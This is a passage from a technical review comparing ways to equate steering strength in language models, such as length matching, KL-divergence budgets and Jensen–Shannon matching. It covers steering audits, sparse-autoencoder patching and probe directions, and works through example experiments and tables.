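where S is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. This term keeps its sign when v is reversed, as the generic effect does, and it becomes large when vᵀFv is small. Weak directions should therefore show the largest generic effects, provided S doesn't shrink along with F. That would fit the table above if the directions with low cosines were also the weak ones.

Vector lengths would help to settle this. Luo and colleagues recorded the length of every added vector and used the lengths to check their reconstruction of the directions, but didn't report them. Every direction in the audit reached the budget, which isn't always possible within a given search range. When Raj matched random directions to CAA vectors by KL, over 99% of attempts succeeded in three models but only 82% in Mistral. If the directions that fail are the weakest, the model will be more sensitive to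 the remaining directions than to a truly random sample.

A better response to the objection than going back to equal length, where a random vector may hardly disturb the model, is to include random directions that reach the KL budget at an ordinary length. PCA directions are good candidates because activations vary a lot along them, and GPT-2 results suggest they also move the output more. The real vector had a larger average effect than any of the 320 PCA directions, so the excessive length of the isotropic vectors probably doesn't explain its whole advantage.

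### Vectors that oppose the user

A vector that beats random directions on one dataset may not have the same effect on another. Luo and colleagues repeated the audit on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, using 512 examples to build the vectors and 1,024 others to test them. In Qwen3-14B, the vector raised the score by 0.37 and its opposite lowered it by 0.90. The vector for DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed the transfer tests, and the one for Gemma-3-27B moved the score by 0.13 in the wrong direction. None of the three vectors passed the accuracy tests or the full comparison with random directions.

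Luo and colleagues then tested the Qwen and DeepSeek vectors on 64 science facts, each written in one version where the user states something false and another where the user is right. A vector that makes a model more truthful should improve performance on the first version without changing it on the second. They scored each model by its preference between complete answers and by the probability of a correct continuation. Steering improved both scores for both models when the user was wrong, but it also lowered three of the four scores when the user was right.

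Those three results look more like a tendency to contradict the user than better factual judgement. The fourth, Qwen's preference between complete answers, was the exception, but the improvement didn't carry over to accuracy, which went from 79.7% to 78.1% when the user was wrong. All four would have looked like successes in an evaluation that included only mistaken users.

Three human raters also judged freely written answers about the same facts. With steering, DeepSeek gave the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong and about 3 points more often when the user was right. The corresponding changes for Qwen were about 2 points and zero. Although the vector seemed to encourage contradiction in DeepSeek's scores, it improved the model's written answers. Nearly all of these answers, however, were cut off at 64 tokens.

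Comparing the steering vector with random directions would not have revealed the problem with contradiction at any KL, because opposing the user is a coherent behaviour that a random direction is unlikely to produce. Matching KL helps separate a particular effect from general disturbance, but it can't identify which concept produced the effect.

That requires a control vector for a competing concept. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built one vector for Kantian ethics and another for utilitarianism in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They scored every answer for both kinds of reasoning. Instructions in the prompt raised the requested framework's score and lowered the other's, but the two vectors had similar effects on both scores. The part that distinguished the vectors made up only 5% to 8% of their squared length,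 and most of the rest amounted to a general request to apply some ethical framework. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which had less in common, pushed the answers in different directions.

### An operating point, not a dose

Luo and colleagues warn that matched KL "fixes an operating point rather than a dose", meaning that a result at 0.1 nats can't be scaled to predict results at a higher or lower KL. In twelve fits, KL grew with the square of the steering strength. The formula predicted that the behaviour change would then grow in proportion to √κ, but the change per unit of √κ wasn't constant.

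A separate experiment with learned directions in Qwen2.5 shows that extrapolation can be misleading. Stronger steering raised the shift in the task score from about 4 to about 12, but the model rarely changed its answers. Only one case reached the preset minimum rate of changed answers, and its KL was 64.66 nats.

The KL budget κ can also affect how well a vector compares with random directions. Suppose the generic effect in the Qwen3-14B audit does come from the second-order term, which is proportional to κ, while the directional effect is proportional to √κ. Cutting the budget from 0.1 to 0.025 nats would then halve the real vector's directional effect, from 4.07 to about 2.0, but quarter the average isotropic effect, from 1.12 to 0.28. The ratio between them would double from about 3.6 to 7.3 with the same vectors. Testing at several budgets would show whether a vector's advantage depends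 on the budget.

### Matching random controls by Jensen–Shannon divergence

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the same principle to the introspection experiments mentioned earlier. Ferrara altered the activations of eight models and asked each whether its computation had changed. A model might answer "yes" in response to general damage rather than the particular change, so the study also included random directions. Ferrara argues that matching the random directions only in length makes this control too weak, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the directions the model uses and does less damage.

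The study instead adjusts the length of the random vector until it produces the same average Jensen–Shannon divergence as the real intervention. For two distributions p and q with average m = ½(p + q), this divergence is

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and, with natural logarithms, never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, which makes it convenient for drastic interventions, where KL can become very large. For small changes it is about a quarter of the KL, so SteerCheck's KL budget of 0.1 nats corresponds to a Jensen–Shannon divergence of roughly 0.025 nats.

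Ferrara calibrated the random control for two models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the random direction produced a KL divergence of 0.231, close to the intervention's 0.234. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, it produced 0.080 against a target of 0.057, which is about 40% too high. If the square law holds, the random vector was about 18% too long. For the other six models, Ferrara used random directions of unit length and did not adjust for their effect on the output.

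The results can't show whether the better control matters, because the models showed no introspective ability for it to account for. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs in the two calibrated models, the answers distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the only model with a well-matched control, almost always answered that nothing had changed.

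Results from some of the uncalibrated models also suggest that a random control of equal length isn't always weaker. Phi-4 reported a change in 58% of runs with a random direction and 30% with the real intervention, and GLM-4-9B did so in 38% and 7%. These figures count "yes" answers and don't measure how much the output changed, so they don't directly contradict Ferrara's argument. They are consistent with the idea that models respond to disturbance in general, and that a random control of equal length can be more or less disruptive than the real intervention.

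Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested a related task in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They added a vector to one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one had been altered. At a relative strength of 4, the model was right 89.6% of the time when they added the vector at layer 0, but only 37.7% of the time at layer 6. They acknowledge that scaling by activation length doesn't ensure equal disruption across training checkpoints. The same problem applies across layers, so part of this gap could reflect how strongly the vector disturbed the model rather than how well the model can locate a change.

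## Length matching and KL matching tested on the same interventions

Most steering studies use only one rule for equating strength, so their results can't show whether another rule would have changed the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues applied two kinds of length matching and two kinds of KL matching to the same interventions, in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They build each intervention for a particular pair of sentences, unlike an ordinary steering vector. But as in ordinary steering, they add a vector to the residual stream and must choose how far to scale it.

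### Patching one sentence with another

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a code, which is a list of coefficients, one per feature. Most coefficients are zero, and none are negative. The decoder approximates the activation by multiplying each feature's direction by its coefficient and adding the results.

Zhang and colleagues used codes to move grammatical number from one sentence to another. A sentence that begins "The schoolgirl near the iceberg" calls for "is", while "The schoolgirls near the iceberg" calls for "are". One sentence of each pair is the donor and the other is the recipient. The researchers ran the model on both, encoded the activations at one layer, and looked only at a group of 6 or 12 features that they had already found to affect the choice of verb. At each token position, the patch is

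v = Σ (donor coefficient − recipient coefficient) × feature direction

with the sum running over the features in the group. They added these vectors to the recipient's activations at every position except the first and the last. If the model then gave the donor's verb a higher logit than the recipient's own verb, they counted a transfer.

The same activation can have several reasonable codes. An encoder computes its coefficients in a single pass, which is fast but imprecise. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2025) proved that such an encoder can't find accurate sparse codes in general, even for problems that have a solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore also refitted the codes by keeping the features that the encoder had switched on and solving for the nonnegative coefficients that best reconstruct the activation.

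A patch from refitted codes can differ from the encoder's patch in both direction and length. If the refitted patch has a larger effect on the verb, the new coefficients may describe grammatical number better, or the patch may just be longer.

### The four controls and the effect gap

The encoder's patch, at its original strength, is the reference. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the refitted patch to match it in four ways:

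- Total length: one multiplier for the whole patch, chosen so that its length over all positions together equals the reference's.
- Length at each position: a separate multiplier at every token position.
- Full KL: one multiplier for the whole patch, chosen so that KL(unpatched ‖ patched) over the full vocabulary equals the reference's.
- Target-excluded KL: the same, but without the two answer tokens.

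The two length rules can give different results here because a patch varies from token to token. They would give the same result with an ordinary steering vector, which is the same at every token.

Zhang and colleagues measured the outcome as the logit of the recipient's verb minus the logit of the donor's verb. A patch's effect is how much it lowers this margin. The effect gap is the absolute difference between the refitted patch's effect and the reference's.

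In one pair of sentences about a schoolgirl and an iceberg, the margin in favour of "is" was 4.92 before patching and −0.23 with the reference patch, which counts as a transfer. The refitted patch left a margin of 0.03 after total-length matching, so "is" stayed barely ahead, and −0.21 after full-KL matching. Someone using the length rule would have concluded that the refitted code failed to carry grammatical number in this sentence. (Zhang and colleagues chose the example after seeing the results, to illustrate the point.)

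The effect gap shows only whether two interventions still differ once their strength is equal, so a small gap doesn't prove that either code is right. The reference comes from an imprecise encoder. The refitted code reconstructs the activation at least as well, but it uses the same dictionary and the same active features, so both codes could miss the same part of how the model handles grammar.

### Results for the refitted codes

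The table shows average effect gaps in logits and how many of the reference's transfers each rule lost. In the gender task, a sentence mentions a male or female worker, and the next word should be "himself" or "herself". The two Llama dictionaries have about 131,000 and 33,000 features.

| Model and task | Inputs | Gap, total length | Gap, full KL | Lost, total length | Lost, full KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
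| Gemma 9B, verbs | 165 | 0.056 | 0.015 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2B, verbs | 62 | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 8B, verbs, large dictionary | 188 | 0.160 | 0.017 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 8B, verbs, small dictionary | 112 | 0.127 | 0.012 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemma 2B, gender | 42 | 0.075 | 0.041 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 8B, large dictionary, new sentences | 304 | 0.181 | 0.021 | 11 | 0 |

Full-KL matching left a smaller gap than total-length matching in all five earlier sets of inputs. The last row is the strongest evidence, because Zhang and colleagues finalized the analysis and the new sentences before running the model on them. The reference patch achieved 175 transfers on those sentences, of which total-length matching lost 11 and full-KL matching lost none. The 95% interval for the difference between the two gaps is 0.131 to 0.191 logits.

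These gaps are small compared with the effects. In the earlier sets, the reference patch typically moved the margin by 3.3 to 4.6 logits, so a gap of 0.18 is around 5% of the effect. The choice of rule matters mostly for inputs where the two verbs end up nearly tied.

Length matching was no better than leaving the refitted patches unscaled at reproducing which inputs transferred under the reference patches. On the new sentences, the unscaled patches lost 3 of the reference's transfers and added 9 others. Matching total length lost 11 and added 1, and matching length at each position lost 10 and added 2, so each method disagreed with the reference on 12 inputs. This is probably because the refitted patches are longer than the reference patches but less effective per unit of length, which makes them too strong when unscaled and too weak when cut to equal length.

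Full KL matching did not always leave the smallest gap. Matching length at each position was feasible for only 24 of the 42 gender inputs, but on those it left a gap of 0.012 logits, compared with 0.047 for full KL and 0.085 for total length. The sample is too small for a useful confidence interval.

This may be because the refitted patch was almost parallel to the reference patch on these inputs (average cosine 0.998), but its length was distributed differently across token positions. Correcting the length at each position therefore nearly rebuilds the reference patch, which a single multiplier can't do, whether it is chosen to match length or KL. This is good evidence that the distribution across positions can matter, but it provides little evidence about vectors that point in different directions, which is the usual situation when people compare steering vectors.

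### Equal length in a different direction

Zhang and colleagues also built patches as a harder test of length matching. They adjusted the donor and recipient codes to turn the patch as far from the reference's direction as their search could turn it. The patch had to keep the reference's length at every position, and the codes had to reconstruct the activations as well as the encoder's codes did. For Gemma 9B, the resulting patches had a median cosine of 0.83 with the reference.

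These patches are equal in strength to the reference under both length rules, but their effects differed from the reference's by an average of 0.752 logits over the 478 inputs where KL matching succeeded. The constructed patch and the reference gave different transfer results on 77 of those inputs. After full-KL matching, the average gap was 0.028 logits, and the transfer results differed on 8 inputs.

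Geometry accounts for much of the original gap. If only the component along the reference patch affects the verb, a cosine of 0.83 removes 17% of the effect, or about 0.7 of 4 logits. Making the patch about 1.2 times as long restores the lost effect. Zhang and colleagues found that a single multiplier of 1.25 matched the average KL over many inputs.

The constructed codes look like a substantially different account of the model's grammar under length matching, but like a weaker version of the same account under KL matching. The KL reading seems better here because a modest change of scale removes almost all of the disagreement. However, full KL has an advantage in this test that it wouldn't have in every comparison.

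### How much of the agreement is built in

Full KL includes the two answer tokens, and the effect gap depends only on those tokens, so matching KL partly matches the effect being tested.

In the extreme case where "is" and "are" hold all the probability, the margin between them determines the whole distribution. For patches that push towards the donor's verb, each KL value corresponds to exactly one margin, so two patches with equal KL must have equal effects, whatever features they contain. In the schoolgirl example, the margins would correspond to a KL of 0.77 nats for the reference, 0.63 for the length-matched patch and 0.76 for the KL-matched patch.

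The search accepts any KL within 1% of the target. In the two-token version of this example, a 1% change in KL corresponds to about 0.014 logits. An average gap of 0.021 logits is not far above what the tolerance alone would allow, so the very small gaps under full KL are less impressive than they look.

In real vocabularies, KL and the margin can disagree because other tokens also hold some of the probability. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues weakened the patch from the grammatical features until its KL equalled that of a patch from six randomly chosen features, about 0.0011 nats. The grammatical patch still moved the margin by 0.73 logits on average, compared with 0.10 for the random one, and had the larger effect on 24 of the 25 inputs they could match. Equal KL doesn't guarantee equal effects when two interventions work through different features. The random patch must have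 changed other tokens more, or pushed the verb in different directions on different inputs.

Target-excluded KL, which omits the answer tokens, is the more direct check. On the new Llama sentences, it left a gap of 0.029 logits, compared with 0.021 under full KL and 0.213 for the unscaled patches, so most of the improvement remains without the answer tokens. It also lost 2 transfers. In the earlier verb sets where Zhang and colleagues tried target-excluded KL, the gap was between 0.008 and 0.023.

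Removing two tokens doesn't remove all information about the answer, though. A patch that makes "are" more likely will probably also make "were" and "have" more likely than "was" and "has". All four stay in the target-excluded distribution, so matching that distribution may still indirectly match grammatical number.

For gender, excluding the answers made agreement worse. On 40 inputs, the gap rose from 0.089 logits without any scaling to 0.139, although every patch reached its KL target. Splitting full KL into three parts helps to locate the problem:

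KL = K_M + p_A K_A + (1 − p_A) K_R

Here p_A is the total unpatched probability of the two answers. K_M is the KL from changes in this total, K_A is the KL over the two answers after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, and K_R is the same for the rest of the vocabulary. Target-excluded matching sets K_R equal to the reference's and doesn't constrain K_M or K_A. On the gender inputs, the term for the rest of the vocabulary moved closer to the reference, while the term for the two answers moved further away.

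Zhang and colleagues don't identify the cause. One possibility is that the model is fairly sure a reflexive pronoun comes next. If so, K_R measures changes within the small probability left for other tokens, and the multiplier that matches it may have little to do with "himself" and "herself".

Neither full KL nor target-excluded KL is neutral on a two-answer task. Full KL tends to make interventions look equally effective, so it is poorly suited to ranking them by effect. Target-excluded KL can set the strength based on tokens that hardly matter. Luo and colleagues match on neutral prompts, which keeps the test answers out of the calibration.

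### One multiplier for many inputs

The close agreement under full KL also depends on running a separate search for each input, using the model's output on that input. People who steer a model usually pick one strength and use it for every input. In a test closer to this practice, Zhang and colleagues chose one multiplier for the constructed patches using some sentences and applied it to others.

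| Model | Inputs | Gap at equal length | Gap, shared KL multiplier | Gap, separate KL multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B | 346 | 0.876 | 0.704 | 0.046 |
| Gemma 2B | 64 | 0.561 | 0.313 | 0.015 |

Matching average KL still beats matching length on average, but by much less. On Gemma 9B, the shared multiplier widened the gap for 216 of the 346 inputs. Many of these were already close to the reference, so a longer patch overshot it. Even the best shared multiplier on the grid, chosen by looking at the effects, left a gap of 0.571.

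Much of the advantage in the earlier tables therefore comes from adapting to each input. A KL budget averaged over a calibration set, like those of Luo and colleagues and Kaneko and colleagues, corrects for a direction that is weak in general, but not for one that is too weak on one sentence and strong enough on the next.

### Inputs that never reach the budget

For some inputs, no multiplier between 0 and 2 produces the required KL. When matching fails, the input keeps the best multiplier the search found. This range limits a constructed patch to twice the length of the reference. Full-KL matching almost always succeeded with refitted codes but often failed with constructed patches, and the next table shows how much the averages change when the failed inputs are excluded.

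| Constructed patches | Inputs matched | Gap before, matched only | Gap before, all | Gap after, matched only | Gap after, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, verbs | 478 of 504 | 0.752 | 0.816 | 0.028 | 0.076 |
| Llama 8B, large dictionary | 92 of 124 | 1.319 | 1.559 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
| Llama 8B, small dictionary | 75 of 106 | 1.234 | 1.494 | 0.041 | 0.197 |

KL matching looks two to five times more accurate when the analysis drops inputs where the constructed patch is too weak to reach the reference patch's KL. These are also the inputs where the two patches differ most. On Gemma 9B, their average gap before matching was 1.975 logits, more than twice that of the inputs where matching succeeded. In the gender task, only 16 of 40 constructed patches reached the reference's KL, and one of the four sentence types had no matches.

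Zhang and colleagues reran 203 failed searches from both kinds of KL matching with a wider range of multipliers, up to 4, and 139 succeeded. On Gemma 9B, the newly matched inputs still had an average gap of 0.392 logits, compared with 0.028 for the inputs matched originally. The typical newly matched patch was more than twice as long as the reference, which may take activations outside their normal range. The same concern applies to the long random vectors in the SteerCheck comparison.

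More inputs fail to match as the KL budget rises, and leaving them out can hide a growing gap. Zhang and colleagues scaled both patches to several budgets of target-excluded KL on Gemma 2B. At the reference's own KL, all 64 inputs matched, with a gap of 0.020. At 1.5 times that KL, only 35 matched, and the gap over all 64 inputs was 0.136. The average gap for the 35 matched inputs was only 0.028, which makes agreement appear to hold up well at higher strength.

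A study that reports only matched inputs can therefore overstate how similar two interventions are. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the search range, the share of inputs matched in each condition, and averages with and without the failures. These precautions still cover only the inputs that enter the test. For the main Gemma 9B comparison, 252 of the original 1,984 sentence pairs passed the earlier checks on the model's answers, the reconstructions and the codes.

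### Other comparisons under more than one rule

The choice of matching rule also matters when comparing a group of features with a single feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied three features in Qwen3-1.7B that respond to philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder. Subtracting any one of them with a coefficient of 500 left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Subtracting all three with the same coefficient filled these texts with placeholders. This looks like evidence that the model needs at least one of the three features to write ordinary prose.

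However, the joint intervention adds a vector 1.91 times as long as one of its three directions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also compared it with a single feature and with random directions at a coefficient of 1,000, which disturbs the residual stream by about the same amount. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs for the joint intervention and 6 of 2,400 for random directions. Length alone doesn't explain the damage, but this control doesn't equalize the change in the output. The three features may have a larger effect partly because they move the model's predictions further than a random vector of the same length does.

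Raj, by contrast, reached the same conclusion with length matching and KL matching. For 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, Raj compared the CAA vector with 20 random directions of equal length and with random directions of equal KL on prompts about other behaviours. The CAA vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while both kinds of random direction had an average effect near zero.

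However, an average does not distinguish the two rules well, because the directional effects of random vectors cancel at any strength. KL matching should change the spread of those effects, meaning how often a random direction does well by luck, but 20 directions per combination is a small sample for measuring that spread. Raj also accepted a KL within 10% of the target, and this comparison has missing cases too, because some matches failed, mostly in Mistral.

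### Ranking methods at equal KL

Kaneko and colleagues use matched KL to rank methods rather than to test whether two interventions agree. Their method, sparse-to-sparse feature learning, trains the features at each layer to predict the features at the next layer. Training starts at the last layer, where the features must reproduce the model's output distribution, and works backwards. They compared it with seven other ways of learning sparse features on eight models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters.

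For each method, the steering vector is the difference in average feature activations between two sets of texts. One task uses positive and negative film reviews, and the other uses correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The researchers added the vector to the features at every layer and scaled it until it produced 0.05 nats of KL per token on development texts. They then measured how far steering shifted the sentiment of 50-token continuations in the first task, and how much it improved accuracy in choosing the correct answer in the second.

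The sparse-to-sparse method came first in 15 of 16 settings, which covered two tasks on each of eight models. In 12 of those 15, its lead over every competitor was statistically significant across five training runs. On GPT-2 Large, for example, it shifted the probability of positive sentiment by 0.197, compared with 0.178 for the best competitor. The exception was sentiment in Pythia-160M, where a method trained directly on the model's output scored 0.158 and sparse-to-sparse scored 0.152. Kaneko and colleagues report the same ranking at budgets of 0.01 and 0.10 nats.

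The circularity in the verb experiments is a smaller problem here because the calibration texts are separate from the test texts and the same strength is used for all test inputs. Sentiment over 50 tokens can also change in many ways, so two methods with equal KL can differ substantially in how much of that KL reflects a change in sentiment. A ranking should detect this kind of difference.

The ranking is stable across budgets, which is close to what the square law would predict. At small strengths, every method's effect grows with the square root of the budget, so going from 0.01 to 0.10 nats should multiply all of the scores by about 3.2 and leave their order unchanged. The result suggests that the methods remain fairly well behaved up to 0.10 nats, but it does not show what would happen at the larger shifts that strong steering often needs.

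Choosing budgets within every method's reach avoids matching failures, though it also means that the weakest method limits how strongly anyone gets to steer.

The truthfulness scores call for some caution. The gain on GPT-2 Large was 0.498, which as a change in accuracy means that about half of the test questions went from wrong to right. At a KL divergence of 0.05 nats per token, the log-probability of a token typically changes by only about 0.3. To flip so many answers, these changes would have to go in the same direction over several tokens and differ between correct and incorrect answers.

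The matched KL also leaves out reconstruction error, which builds up over the layers. On GPT-2 Large, inserting the sparse-to-sparse features at all layers shifted the output by 0.083 nats before any steering, and a transcoder, one of the competing methods, shifted it by 0.137. Both exceed the steering budget of 0.05. Someone choosing a method in practice would care about the total shift, and might find that a plain steering vector does better because it adds no reconstruction error.

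Kaneko and colleagues don't rank the methods at equal vector length, so we can't tell from their study whether matching KL changed the order. They also note that equal KL doesn't guarantee that two methods are equally specific to the concept.

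## Using KL budgets across layers and models

Kaneko and colleagues gave eight models the same KL budgets, but they ranked steering methods only within each model. Comparing results between models, or between layers of one model, is a more demanding use of a KL budget. Sadeghi and Becker made the most detailed attempt at such a comparison when they studied whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best for steering towards it.

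A probe classifies a text, for example as true or false, using a weighted sum of an activation's dimensions, with fixed weights. Researchers often reuse good probes as steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker tested this practice in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model. They compared directions at a fixed KL divergence from the unsteered model on neutral text.

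### From the best probe to the mean difference

The CAA vector is the mean difference, written Δμ here. It ignores how much activations vary within each class. The Fisher discriminant, a standard statistical probe, corrects for this by turning away from directions in which texts of the same class already differ a lot. Sadeghi and Becker connect the two with a family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

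Here Σ is the within-class covariance, I is the identity matrix, and each w_λ has length 1. A small λ gives a direction close to the discriminant, and a very large λ gives the mean difference.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the class means differ by 1 in each, but the variance within a class is 9 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. The mean difference points along (1, 1). At λ = 0, the discriminant points along (0.11, 1) and almost ignores the noisy first dimension. At λ = 5, the average of the two variances, it points along (0.43, 1).

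Sadeghi and Becker call this average variance τ and measure λ in multiples of it. Raw values of λ would be hard to compare between models, because τ is about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma.

Steering with a direction w here adds a‖h‖w to the activation h, so a sets the strength relative to the norm of each token's activation. The neutral-text KL measurements use 200 Wikipedia sentences for each of 14 directions. For a small push, the steering effect grows in proportion to a, as the square root of KL does, so the square-root interpolation described earlier also suits the steering effect.

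### A separate budget for each model

In Llama and Qwen, the budget is the KL that the mean difference produces at a relative strength of 0.1. The same relative strength produces about 100 times as much KL in Gemma, so Sadeghi and Becker used 0.01 there. The next table gives the resulting budgets for three concepts. The third, "unknown", concerns questions the model can't answer.

| Model | Activation length | Relative strength | Length of added vector | Budget, truthfulness (nats) | Budget, sentiment (nats) | Budget, "unknown" (nats) |
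|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | about 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0013 | 0.0016 | 0.0012 |
| Qwen | about 40 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.0020 | 0.0024 | 0.0018 |
| Gemma | about 40,000 | 0.01 | 400 | 0.0020 | 0.0028 | 0.0018 |

Vectors of length 1, 4 and 400 change these models' outputs by similar amounts, so the models can't usefully be compared at equal vector length. Equal relative strength works well for Llama and Qwen but is wrong by a factor of ten for Gemma.

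Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to Gemma's long activations, but relative strength already corrects for length. A more likely explanation is that much of that length lies in directions the later layers hardly use. Steering by a tenth of the total length would then be a large change relative to the part those layers do use.

The budgets in the table are all small. A KL divergence of 0.002 nats corresponds to shifting an even choice between two tokens to about 53/47. Luo and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 nats, which is 36 to 83 times as large as those in the table.

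Because the budgets differ, Sadeghi and Becker mostly compare models by ratios, dividing each direction's steering effect by the effect of Δμ in the same model at the same budget. For truthfulness, the effect is the change in the margin between the log-probabilities of the true answer and the most likely false answer. Δμ moved this margin by 0.33 in Llama, 0.60 in Qwen and 0.56 in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker describe the effect in Qwen and Gemma as about twice that in Llama at the same side effect, but Llama's budget was a third lower. If the effect grows with the square root of KL, Llama would reach about 0.41 at 0.0020 nats. The effects in Qwen and Gemma would then be about 40–50% larger than Llama's, rather than 70–80%.

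### The best probe and the best steering vector

For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe and the best steering vector differed in all three models. Probing worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the vector is much closer to the mean difference.

The gap varied by concept. The best truthfulness probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ at the same KL. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, and an intermediate direction beat it by 27% to 56% on new data. Much of that advantage arose because the probe used long reviews while steering used short prompts. When both used the same prompts, the advantage vanished in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen.

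In the same data, how well a probe direction steers compared with Δμ depends partly on whether the two are matched by KL or by relative strength. At λ = τ, the KL budget allows a push along the probe direction 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along Δμ, because the probe direction disturbs neutral text less. Matching by relative strength would remove this extra push, which for truthfulness would only strengthen the conclusion. But in Gemma, the best sentiment probe has exactly the same effect as Δμ at equal KL, and would have only about 67% to 77% of that effect at equal relative strength, if effects are proportional to strength.

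Sadeghi and Becker tried the third concept on 4,000 factual questions. They built the vector from questions a model never answered correctly in six attempts and questions it answered correctly at least once. Steering towards "unknown" should make the model say it doesn't know. Among wrong answers the model repeated in at most two of five further attempts, abstentions rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random direction at the same KL raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points. Among wrong answers the model gave consistently, the real vector raised abstentions by only 5, 4 and 2 points.

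A linear map fitted on neutral text also carried directions from one model to another. The transferred mean-difference vector kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own vector. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, and in 11 of 12 cases this was a larger share than the steering vector kept. Both steering vectors act on the target model at that model's own KL budget, so comparing their effects doesn't require converting nats between models.

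The exact budget mattered little within the range Sadeghi and Becker checked. They reread their curves at a quarter, half, twice and four times each budget, and the best steering direction was always at 3τ or beyond. This sixteen-fold range of KL corresponds to only a four-fold range of steering strength. The largest KL was about 0.011 nats, so the result may not hold at 0.1 nats.

### Rotations that can't reach the budget

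Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison with a method that rotates the activation towards w without changing its length. A gate, which is a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the angle of rotation. The gate is 1 for activations that point away from w and 0 once the cosine between the activation and w exceeds about 0.008.

For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, even a rotation setting of 40 degrees didn't reach the KL budget. In Llama, the gate for the mean difference was closed on nearly all the texts, so a larger angle would have changed almost nothing. Sadeghi and Becker therefore leave these two comparisons undefined. In the other four cases, the best direction for steering was again closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was.

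The gate also shows a weakness of measuring KL on neutral text. For one intermediate truthfulness direction in Qwen, the gate averaged 0.04 on neutral text and 0.16 on the task. Matching KL on neutral text then permits a large angle, which takes full effect only on the task. For Δμ, the gate was more open on neutral text, at 0.89 compared with 0.67 on the task.

Under rotation, intermediate truthfulness directions outperformed Δμ by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen, but this may be because the gate let them act more strongly on the task. Ordinary addition has no gate, but a vector can still affect test questions much more strongly than Wikipedia sentences.

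### Tokenizers that split text differently

A budget in nats per token depends on how much text a token covers. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) recommends dividing KL by the length of the text in bytes when models have different tokenizers. In plain English text, a byte is one character.

Suppose model A splits a 600-byte passage into 150 tokens and model B splits it into 200. Both have a budget of 0.1 nats per token.

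| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 150 | 200 |
| KL for the passage at 0.1 nats per token | 15 nats | 20 nats |
| KL per byte | 0.025 nats | 0.033 nats |
| Budget per token that gives 0.025 nats per byte | 0.1 nats | 0.075 nats |

At equal KL per token, model B can move a third further from its unsteered predictions over the same passage. Correcting for this would lower its steering strength by about 13%, since KL grows with the square of the strength. The correction would be larger for a language that one tokenizer splits into many more tokens than the other.

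Comparing models by bytes has its own problems. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, examine bits per byte, a common measure of how well a model predicts text. It equals the number of tokens per byte multiplied by the average loss per token. They calculated it for untrained models that give every token the same probability. The scores still depended on the tokenizer. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens gives the best score, and two published tokenizers with a vocabulary of 200,000 differ by 0.88 bits per byte.

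This bias doesn't carry over to steering, because steering KL compares a model with itself. An unsteered model has a KL of zero under any tokenizer, so the baseline is the same for every vocabulary. The number of tokens per byte still matters, but dividing the total KL by the number of bytes accounts for it.

Dividing by bytes doesn't help if the experimenter measures KL at a single position, as Sadeghi and Becker do after each neutral sentence. Suppose the next word is either "sunny" or "sunless", and steering changes their probabilities from 50/50 to 65/35. If both words are single tokens, the KL is 0.047 nats. If another model's tokenizer splits them into "sun" followed by "ny" or "less", the next-token distribution doesn't change, so the measured KL is zero and the change appears one token later. Measuring over a fixed stretch of text, rather than a fixed number of tokens, would avoid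 most of this problem.

### Confidence and the choice of neutral text

Models also differ in how confident their predictions are on the neutral text. As the two-token example showed, a more confident distribution needs a larger push to produce the same KL.

Matching models by KL on neutral text can give a confident model too much steering on the task. Suppose model A is evenly split between two tokens on neutral text, model B is split 90/10, and steering at the same strength shifts the logit difference equally in both. Matching them at a small KL on neutral text then gives model B 1.67 times the steering strength. On a test question where both models are evenly split, model B's logit difference moves 1.67 times as far, and its KL is about 2.8 times as large. Model B would look easier to steer only because it predicts neutral text more confidently.

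Choosing a neutral text on which both models are equally confident would reduce this problem, but it is hard to do for many models at once. The text's format also matters. Sadeghi and Becker gave all three models plain sentences without their usual chat formatting, which may leave some models less sure of what comes next than others.

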